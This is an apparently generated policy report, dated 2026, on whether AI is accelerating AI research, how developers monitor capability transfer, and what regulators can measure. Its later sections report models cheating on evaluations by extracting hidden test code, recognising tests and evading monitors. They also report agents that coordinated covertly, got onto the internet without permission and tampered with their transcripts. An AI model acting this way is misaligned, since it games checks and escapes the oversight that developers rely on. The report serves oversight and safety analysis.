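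METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. But Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, and it seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method can therefore double the pace of progress without any automation of research, and METR thinks causes other than AI contributed in late 2025.

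*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose each source normally contributes half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3² = 9 times the labour.

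Cotra's range for this step is 4 to 9 times. It then rises to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Other estimates differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares three others, listed here with Cotra's:

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of researchers' work needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
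| AI Futures Project's forecasting model | About 8 times |
| Cotra | About 10 times |
| Anthropic, as implied by its statements about Mythos Preview | About 40 times |

The last figure, 40, comes from Anthropic's statement that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which its staff had reported as 4. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this figure. By autumn, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12. If those reports and METR's findings are both roughly right, 40 was far too high, and a company relying on it would have expected the acceleration much later than it came.

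If researchers kept doing the same mix of tasks, a tenfold speed-up would also mean that models were helping a great deal with the design and interpretation of experiments. Under Amdahl's law, nobody can work ten times as fast unless AI speeds up at least 90% of the job, and coding takes up less than that. But if researchers replaced thinking with large numbers of low-effort trials, as in Kwa's argument, research could speed up a lot while the models' own judgement stayed poor.

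### New mathematics and cryptography

In mathematics, AI systems have produced research that experts recognise as new. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of these.

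That is an extraordinary rate for open research problems, and it is useful because readers can tell a proof from a failed attempt. Suppose a model tried 4,000 open questions in experimental AI research and got 372 right. If reviewers accepted all of those and just 5% of the wrong answers, they would let through 181 bad results, and about a third of the published findings would be false. If they accepted 20% of the wrong answers, about two thirds would be false.

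Mathematicians can check a proof without a program. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can verify, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Mathematicians have to read the rest, but a proof contains everything they need to find a mistake in it, even a wrong sign. Readers of an experimental paper don't have all the information they need to check it. For example, if an agent reran a training job twenty times and reported the best result, they couldn't discover that from the paper alone.

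A day before OpenAI's release, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that much of theoretical computer science relied on. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent, but the new one lowers it to 1.9992. The other concerns finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

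For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent reduces the number of steps by about 1%, ignoring constant factors. An automatic speed test would have given this discovery almost no credit. It matters because computer scientists had used the old assumption to argue that many other problems are hard, and they had done so long before any model tried the problem. A famous conjecture comes with a question, a standard of success and a reason to care. A model that settles one therefore hasn't had to come up with these itself, which is the stage of research where models have been tested least.

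Cryptography is the area of mathematics closest to the search for vulnerabilities. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers, with results that an internal Claude model had found. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some of these systems. The proofs have been verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

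Research includes judgements that no proof checker can make. Lean could confirm that the attack works as stated, but people had to work out what it meant for the codes in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the current US standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to those standards.

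Attacking a cryptographic scheme resembles attacking software, since in both cases the model looks for a false assumption the designers made. The lattice result could therefore be a case of security skill carrying over to research. It could equally come from the model's mathematical skill, which would also explain the three papers on the defenders' side. Because a general model is trained in both security and mathematics, there is no way to tell from its results which skill was responsible.

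The mathematical results show that models can sometimes have original ideas, even though experts found hardly any new mechanisms in agents' machine learning submissions to MLS-Bench. The mathematical results came from newer, unreleased models, so part of the difference may be their strength. The rest may come from the feedback, because a model can find a wrong step in a proof by reasoning alone, but to test a training method it has to run an experiment and interpret a noisy result.

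### What experts agree and disagree about

At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, participants agreed that leading companies already used their best models to build better ones, and most expected this to increase. They disagreed about what would happen as automation spread, and Toner and colleagues sort their expectations into four patterns:

| Pattern | What happens as AI takes over more of the work |
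|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next, and people drop out of the process |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but each improvement takes so much more effort that progress levels off |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do |

The workshop's most useful finding was that new evidence might not settle the argument, because both sides could explain it away. For example, people who expect an explosion can say the mathematical results show research ability arriving first where it is easiest to measure, while those who expect a bottleneck can say that proofs are unusually easy to check, so the results mostly mean that research will reach the next obstacle sooner.

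The findings from inside the companies are open to the same disagreement. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, which is some evidence against an early fizzle. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, which is consistent with the last two patterns in the table. But a bottleneck in planning would show up only after the other work had become much faster, which happened very recently.

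Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that excels at AI research would be good at much else. Some thought it obviously would be, while others expected every new field to need its own costly data. The answer depends partly on *sample efficiency*, or how few examples a model needs to learn a new task. Sample efficiency also affects how easily a model could learn research judgement. Few records exist of why researchers chose one question over another, so a model might learn this skill soon if it needs a dozen examples, but would struggle if it needs thousands.

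### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

Forecasters who want a date have to quantify this disagreement. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, does so openly. In the scenario, a *superhuman coder* arrives in March 2027. This AI can do all the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. A *superhuman AI researcher*, which matches the best people at every intellectual part of AI research, follows in August.

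The five months in between come from two assumptions. The forecast behind the scenario first asks how long the step would take if people did all the work, and answers four years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10. It then divides by the speed-up that AI itself provides, which it puts at 5 times for the superhuman coder and 25 times for the superhuman researcher. If the speed-up grows by the same proportion with each bit of progress, a step of *L* human years takes

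*L* × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln(25/5) = 0.099 × *L* years

For *L* = 4 this gives 4.8 months, which matches the scenario. The forecast also includes a 15% chance that the step takes no time, because a superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. That would require coding skill to transfer completely to research, or whatever produced the coding skill to have produced research skill as well.

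The next table shows when the superhuman researcher arrives if the superhuman coder appears on schedule. In the last column, the speed-up stays at 2 instead of growing.

| Length of the step if people did all the work | Speed-up grows from 5 to 25 | Speed-up stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| 1.5 years | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 years | August 2027 | March 2029 |
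| 10 years | March 2028 | March 2032 |

With the scenario's own speed-ups, even a tenfold disagreement about the difficulty of research judgement moves the date by less than a year. The forecast is short mainly because of the assumption that a superhuman coder would speed up progress fivefold. If people's judgement or the supply of computing power limited the speed-up to twofold, uncertainty about the length of the step would spread the plausible dates over five years.

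So far events have kept up with the scenario, in which AI doubles the pace of improvement in methods by late 2026 and triples it in January 2027. Cotra interprets the evidence from Anthropic as showing a speed-up in methods of 2 to 3 times in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of schedule. METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, would correspond to a speed-up in methods of about 1.8 times, which is roughly on schedule or slightly behind.

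The scenario places the superhuman coder in March 2027, and there is no public record of one yet. GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating means it is comparable to a good mid-career engineer, well below the best. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But events so far all belong to the part of the scenario before the superhuman coder. Forecasters who think the next step takes 1.5 human years and those who think it takes ten would have made the same predictions for 2026, so the scenario's accuracy so far doesn't favour either view.

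## How developers can monitor transfer

Outsiders see a model's scores when a company releases it, after many kinds of training have changed it at once. The company itself has saved versions of the model from along the way, called *checkpoints*, and knows what training came between them. It can therefore measure transfer in its own models, with a procedure such as this:

1. Test the same checkpoints on narrow technical tasks and on research tasks, with the same tools and budget.
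2. Track a general capability index, and compare each narrow score with the score that the index predicts.
3. If a narrow score is far above the prediction, run the full set of research tests, including the slow and expensive ones.
4. Test during training and before staff start using the model, as well as before release.
5. Act at a level some way below each capability threshold, and test again before the model could have covered the remaining distance.

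### Two scores from the same checkpoint

Suppose a developer trains a model on security tasks for two weeks and then on a mixture of everything for another two. It tests the model before, between and after, with these invented results:

| Checkpoint | Finding and exploiting flaws | Debugging research code | Designing experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| After security training | 60 | 56 | 30 |
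| After mixed training | 64 | 66 | 36 |

Security training added 20 points on flaws and 6 on debugging, a transfer ratio of 6/20 = 0.3. It added nothing on experimental design, a ratio of 0. Comparing only the first and last rows would give ratios of 16/24 = 0.67 for debugging and 6/24 = 0.25 for design, which are too high because they include gains that came from the mixture, not the security training.

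The developer also needs to track the debugging and design scores separately. Their average would have risen by 3 points after the security training, hiding that the whole gain was in debugging, the part of research that resembles software work. To estimate how much of that gain any extra training would have produced, the developer could train a second copy of the model on an unrelated skill for the same two weeks.

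Running every test on every checkpoint would take too much time and labor. A program can score a debugging test, but Kirgis and colleagues' whole-project tests took six days each and needed researchers to grade the papers. The developer therefore needs a quick way to choose which checkpoints to put through the slow tests.

### Departures from the trend

Cyber scores normally rise from one model to the next, so a score well above what the model's general capability predicts is a more useful signal than a record score. Suppose a developer's past models scored about 45 on its cyber test at a general capability index of 150, and 2 points more for each further point on the index. A new checkpoint with an index of 156 should then score about 57. If past models have all scored within 5 points of the prediction, a score of 72 is a clear departure, and the developer should run the full research suite.

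If the research scores are also unexpectedly high, the security skill may have carried over, or the training may have improved something that the index doesn't measure. The stage-by-stage scores can help distinguish these explanations.

Developers who watch only for narrow scores that depart from the trend would miss research gains that come from a broad improvement. Such an improvement might raise the index from 150 to 160 and the cyber score from 45 to 65, exactly as predicted, while research ability rose just as much. Developers should therefore also run the research tests when the index rises fast, even if every narrow score is on trend.

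OpenAI had an alarm of this kind in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of internal tests showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. By 7 August the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating in cyber. It restricted the model's network access, paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. By the model's release four weeks later, it had also run its self-improvement tests and rated Astra below High on them.

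### Testing before the model goes to work

Developers need to test a model's research ability before release, because any acceleration of AI research starts with the company's own researchers, who use the model before customers do. For misuse tests, release is a sensible deadline because that is when outsiders gain access.

An early test has to use an unfinished model. METR (2026) evaluated an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reached its conclusions on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before publication. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of a strong result on a nanoGPT speedrun and information from Anthropic. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Early conclusions leave time to act, but further training could make them out of date, so the developer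 still has to test the final version.

Tests and training runs can themselves also cause harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models exploited systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then stopped some work in its research clusters and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI gathered evidence from smaller ones.

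OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tool-use evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, so developers have to account for it when planning a training run.

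### How large a margin

A score near a threshold often can't show which side of it a model is on. GPT-6 Astra fixed 32 of OpenAI's 41 research bugs, or 78%. With one trial per task, the usual approximation for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of tasks. Here that gives 13 points either way. A more accurate method for small samples puts the 95% interval at about 63% to 88%.

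Suppose the threshold were 85%. Astra's score is below it, but the interval includes it, so Astra's true success rate could still be 85% or higher. A model whose true success rate was exactly 85% would get 32 or fewer right about 15% of the time. To be reasonably confident that a model is below the threshold, the developer would need the whole interval to lie below 85%, which on this test means a score of 30 or fewer. The developer should treat a score of 31 as a possible crossing.

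More tasks would reduce the margin of error, but getting it down to 5 points would take about 260. Repeating the same 41 tasks helps less. It averages out the luck of individual attempts, but those 41 bugs may still be easier or harder than is typical of the company's research.

The margin also has to cover growth between tests. If an ability doubles every *d* months and the developer acts when the model reaches 1/*m* of the threshold, a model just below that level will reach the threshold itself after

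*d* × log₂(*m*) months.

A margin of a factor of two covers one doubling, so with a doubling time of four months, the developer must test at least every four months. A margin of a factor of four covers two doublings and would allow eight months between tests.

Those are upper limits, because testing and installing safeguards also take time. If they take six weeks, the four months shrink to two and a half. If the ability also doubles every 2.9 months, as METR's software time horizon has since 2024, the developer has less than seven weeks between tests. The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, which is a poor assumption if AI is speeding up AI research. A developer should therefore shorten the interval as soon as its index starts to rise faster.

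### What three companies require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have written policies on AI research ability, with different thresholds:

| Company | Threshold for AI research ability | Warning before the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Estimates of how much AI is speeding up the company's research |
| OpenAI | High (help comparable to a mid-career engineer) and Critical (full automation, or five times the 2024 pace for several months) | Indicative scores on its self-improvement tests |
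| Google | Substantial acceleration over historical rates, and full automation of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | Alert thresholds below each level |

As written, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the policy closest to the procedure above. Under it, Google checks various checkpoints after a post-training run for a material change in ability, using general benchmarks among other evidence. Google sets each alert threshold low enough to give warning if a model might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds.

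The framework doesn't specify the size of the safety margin or the time between tests. Google may also adjust an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the real threshold. That is reasonable when the first setting was too cautious, but repeated adjustments could use up the margin. The essay *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's internal judgement.

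Google has a good argument for counting its own research progress as evidence. No outsider is likely to put much more effort into AI research with Google's models than Google does, so the pace of the company's research is a fair guide to how much the models help. Cyberattacks are different, because outsiders may work harder than the company's testers to draw out what a model can do. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, adds that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

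The full assessment comes before a model's first external deployment. If a model has reached one of the research thresholds, Google must also review the risk before any high-risk internal use, but it may continue developing the model in the meantime. This order leaves a gap for a threshold that concerns research inside the company, because a model could help develop its successor before the full assessment is due.

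OpenAI's policy covers the same stages less evenly. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to building adequate safeguards before it deploys a very capable model. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the 2025 version did not yet specify the responses to Critical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, after the alarm over Astra, it had decided it needed a broader approach covering training as well as deployment.

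Another essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical threshold would be reached too late. OpenAI would have to observe several months of progress at five times the old pace before this condition was met, and seven months at that pace contain almost three years' worth of progress. The essay also objects that OpenAI never defines a "generation" of models precisely enough to measure. The first objection matters more for monitoring, because a threshold that depends on months of past acceleration would give no warning even if "generation" were better defined. OpenAI's other condition for Critical, an agent better than human research scientists, could be met sooner.

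Anthropic has changed its threshold as its models improved. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has had six versions since September 2023. The March 2025 version separated the ability to automate entry-level research from the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. By August 2026, the company was comparing its pace of progress with a twofold speedup. Revisions can correct a bad threshold, but a developer that changes both its tests and its thresholds should also report the new model's results against the old tests and thresholds at least once.

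METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. A company in that position would be almost at Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's fivefold condition. Whether it met Google's threshold would depend on what counts as "substantial".

### Using an index to detect acceleration

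Anthropic and OpenAI have built their own versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI and OECI. Mowshowitz discusses AECI in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OECI in his review of the GPT-6.2 system card. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, explains that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few of its scores overlap with Epoch AI's public data, so outsiders can't compare AECI directly with Epoch AI's index.

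Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then dividing the second slope by the first. If the index used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 28, the ratio is 2. Because the index measures general progress, the ratio can pick up an effect of AI on research that none of the company's research tests would reveal.

The alarm is slow, however. If the pace doubles from 14 points a year to 28, the index is only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months and 7 points above after six. If individual models often miss the trend by 4 points, the change won't be clear until about the sixth month, when the company has already made what used to be a year's progress. A faster-rising index also doesn't show the cause, which could be a new training method or more computing power.

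Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how hard it is to use such an estimate near a threshold. In the public version, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

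With so much uncertainty, 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that, as of 15 July, the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later, by which time an ability that doubles every four months would have nearly doubled.

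If Anthropic had planned to act at 1.5, it could have started preparing without first settling whether the true figure was above 2. A lower action level brings more false alarms, so it makes sense only if the first response takes fairly little effort, such as extra tests, more frequent estimates or an outside review. METR's later estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, would have justified that response even at the low end of the interval.

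### Scores that mislead

These procedures assume that a test score reflects what a model can do, but that assumption can fail in several ways. Once a model gets almost everything right, its score can't show further gains. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, so a developer that relied on that test would see no jump from a better successor and would not run the research tests.

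A faulty grading program can cap scores below the maximum. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find 183 known flaws in browser components. OpenAI found that the public grader couldn't accurately trace an attack to the flaw it was meant to use, which limited the scores models could get. OpenAI added a second agent to check which flaw an attack had used. Without this check, a developer might have attributed the limit to the models.

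Testers can also put too little effort into drawing out a model's abilities. Astra's first working browser exploit took 29 hours, so a test with an eight-hour limit would have recorded a failure. Refusals can also make a test understate a model's abilities. On a set of 60 biology questions with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63%, but 90% if OpenAI counted its refusals as correct.

Anthropic deliberately limited what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research. A developer should test research ability on a version of its model without such limits, because its own staff may use one. OpenAI gave METR access to both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a version with fewer restrictions.

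METR's evaluation of Sol ran into a different problem. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon on software tasks, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

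| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

No way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats is clearly right. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the five tasks are left out. The 30% figure is too low if the model could have solved some of the five honestly, and the 80% figure is too high if it couldn't. The 60% figure relies on only five tasks, which may be the ones that were hardest to cheat on. When METR discarded Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

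If time horizons double every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress. Even when all cheating counts as failure, the interval from 5 to 40 hours spans a year of progress. The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes halting development when a model's time horizon reaches two months, or roughly 340 working hours. Sol would have been far below that limit at 11.3 hours, but possibly close to it at 270.

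METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. Developers therefore have good reason to collect several kinds of evidence, since the trend still supported a judgement when the main test had failed. A developer in the same position should report all three figures, close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks. It should also vary the instructions, because METR thinks their exact wording can change how often a model cheats.

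Some leaks of test information are harder to detect than open cheating. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, each question had exactly one correct answer out of five. The instructions didn't include this fact, but some interim checkpoints inferred it from a name in the test environment. A higher score at a later checkpoint could therefore be due entirely to its having used the clue, which would make any transfer ratio calculated from the scores worthless.

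Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI saw more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does at work, so a developer should compare its test scores with its record on similar tasks for the developer's own staff. If it solves half of the test bugs but most of the similar bugs that staff give it, the test score is probably too low. OpenAI has also found that newer models can sometimes evade monitoring, so a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence than it used to be.

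### Cyber scores as an early warning

The case for using cyber scores as an alarm is mostly practical. Developers can run the tests early and often, because a program can check many of the results, and a successful attack is hard to explain away. In OpenAI's record, the first Critical rating in cyber also came before the first High rating in self-improvement. But several models from 2026 show how unreliable the signal is:

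| Model | Cyber ability | AI research ability | Value of the cyber score as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Strongest of any Anthropic release so far | Judged to be in line with current trends | Apparently a false alarm |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Below High | A false alarm for this model, or eleven weeks' warning of the next |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | Below High | False alarm |
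| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | Correct, but no different from Sol's |
| Kimi K3 | Well behind the leading US models | Close to GPT-5.6 Sol on AI4AI-Bench | A miss |

The first row comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic judged that the model remained well below its own human researchers and engineers. The description "in line with current trends" offers only limited reassurance, because METR thought it plausible that the pace of progress had already nearly doubled by July. If it had, a model that kept to the trend in September would still be part of a rapid acceleration.

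How much false alarms matter depends on how the developer responds to them. Suppose a developer saves 24 checkpoints in a year, and research ability jumps at three of them. The cyber score departs from its trend at two of those three, and also at five of the other 21. If the developer runs the full research suite only after these departures, it runs the suite seven times instead of 24, and five of the runs find nothing unusual. Those five runs are reasonable if each takes a week and some expert time, but false alarms would be much harder to justify if each one halted a training run.

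Missing a jump in research ability is the more serious problem, and a more sensitive cyber test might not catch it, because the model's security skill may not have changed at all. The developer can limit the damage by also running the full research suite on a fixed schedule, as often as its margin requires. It should then run the next research test early if the cyber score departs from what was expected, but never postpone a test because the score is normal.

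The schedule matters most for a developer that removes attack material from its training data, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The new model's cyber scores are not comparable with those of the developer's earlier models, so the developer would have to reassess how cyber scores relate to general capability before using them as a warning sign.

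## What regulators can require and check

Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them, while outsiders often first learn about a model when the company announces it. If automated research becomes a large competitive advantage, a company may keep its best model to itself for longer, and tests of released models would then reveal less about what the company can do.

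The signs of research automation are mostly in company records, such as those showing who approved a training run, how much computing power AI agents used and how often a reviewer rejected a model's analysis. Companies publish some of this information, but Toner and colleagues call what is published patchy. The information can be expensive to collect or commercially sensitive, and companies may prefer to publish figures that attract investors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic released those figures voluntarily in September, after most of the change had happened.

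In its November primer, the UK institute AISI explains why governments need to know about such changes early. Faster research could lead sooner to abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it could outpace efforts to measure abilities, assess risks and test safeguards. AISI also warns that each generation of models shapes the next one more as AI does more of the work. The extreme case is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve their successors without human intervention. A government worried about this needs to know how much research people have handed over to AI and whether testing and oversight are keeping up, neither of which a model's cyber score measures.

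### Fourteen measures of research automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics to fill this gap. They designed the metrics to track automation, its effect on AI progress and people's ability to oversee it, but most would also provide some evidence about transfer:

| Metric | What it could reveal about transfer | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
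|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Whether research skill rises along with a narrow skill | Developers and outside testers | Most tests cover software work, and the answers can leak into training data |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Which research tasks still benefit from a person | Whoever runs the trial | The people taking part differ from one trial to the next |
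| Planted sabotage | Whether a model with better security skills gets past the company's monitors | Developer | A model told to misbehave may act unlike one that does so unprompted |
| Tests for cheating, sabotage and other unwanted behaviour | Whether a more skilled model's research is less trustworthy | Developers and outside testers | Models may recognise the test |
| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Whether better methods are arriving faster | Developer, with rough outside estimates | Larger training runs can produce the same fall |
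| Staff surveys | Which stages of research AI speeds up | Developer | People misjudge their own speed |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has moved from engineering to choosing what to do | Managers who approve the decisions | Staff may play down AI's part |
| How researchers spend their time | Which stages people have handed over | Developer, through tracking software | Time on a task says little about the quality of the work |
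| Defects in AI-made work | Whether the model's research is sound or only fast | Developer's review records | Mistakes in an analysis may surface years later |
| AI subversion incidents | Whether models use their skills against the research process | Developer's monitoring logs | Better monitoring raises the count |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people can do the same research | Personnel department, with some public data | Hiring also follows funding and strategy |
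| Distribution of computing power | Whether agents are doing more of the research | Developer's computing records | Companies sort their work differently |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether computing is replacing labour | Finance department | Larger training runs and chip prices also change it |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Which research decisions a model can take alone | Developer | Practice may differ from the written rules |

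None of these metrics measures transfer directly, because a company-wide total can't show which training caused a change. A regulator would have to compare them with the dates when narrow skills improved sharply and ask the developer what else had changed in between.

The most informative measure of autonomous research ability is AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run or dividing computing power between teams. Developers could add a short survey to the form used to approve each such decision, with questions on whether AI supplied the options, analysed the evidence or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. If models had only become better at coding, their role in these decisions should grow slowly. A sudden rise soon after a jump in security skill would be a reason to check whether that skill had carried over to research, though the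 company might just have started to trust its models more.

The capital share is much easier to collect. It is

computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it spends another $2 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 83%, even though AI does no more of the research. If the price of computing falls by a third instead, the share drops to 67%. The capital share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how computing power is divided between training runs and the agents that staff use for research.

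Records of researchers' time can mislead regulators about what AI can do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 20 on coding, 8 on designing experiments and 12 on other work. AI cuts the coding to 5 hours, and the researcher divides the 15 freed hours between design and the other work in the old proportions. Design now takes 14 hours, or 35% of the week instead of 20%. That increase doesn't show whether AI is good at design. To judge that, the regulator would also need to know how many experiments the researcher designed and how good they were.

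Subversion incidents are cases in which a model works against the research process, for example by sabotaging an experiment, changing test results or hiding what it did. Security skill can matter here even if it never improves a model's science, because the model can use it to defeat the monitoring that makes the research trustworthy. In the Hugging Face case of summer 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cyber tests to complete in isolation from each other. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

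The number of incidents a company reports depends heavily on what share of attempts it catches. If models make 200 attempts in one quarter and the monitors catch 20%, the company reports 40. If they make 100 attempts in the next quarter and better monitors catch 60%, it reports 60, so the count rises even though the number of attempts has halved. Planted sabotage can help correct this by providing an estimate of the detection rate. Dividing 40 by 0.2 and 60 by 0.6 recovers the true figures of 200 and 100. But real attempts may be harder to catch than planted ones, in which case the corrected figures would still be too low.

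Most of the 14 metrics record automation that has already happened, and they could miss the most important step. If AI did 95% of research work instantly, Amdahl's law would still limit the speed-up to 20 times because people would have to do the other 5%. Automating the last 5% would add only 5 percentage points to the measured share, but it would remove that limit. Toner and colleagues also expect little evidence of progress on ideas and strategy until shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly models move from engineering to experiments and then to ideas.

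A common list of tasks would make such movement easier to see. Epoch AI hopes its list of AI research tasks will give companies a shared vocabulary. On its scale, 1 means AI is only occasionally convenient, 3 means it does large parts of a task under close direction, and 4 means it completes most of a task from a general request. Regulators should ask for the rating of each task, because an average can hide the difference between engineering tasks and tasks that require judgement. If 40 engineering tasks rose from 3 to 4 while 20 tasks that require judgement stayed at 1, the average would rise from 2.3 to 3.

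Spending records would also help to show whether automated research would keep accelerating or run out of easy improvements. Economists summarise this as *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those values held and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates are very uncertain, partly because outsiders don't know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

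### Checking what companies report

A regulator also has to know whether these figures are right. Companies could understate their automation to avoid government intervention or overstate it to attract investors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest having outside organisations run the surveys and corroborate the companies' results.

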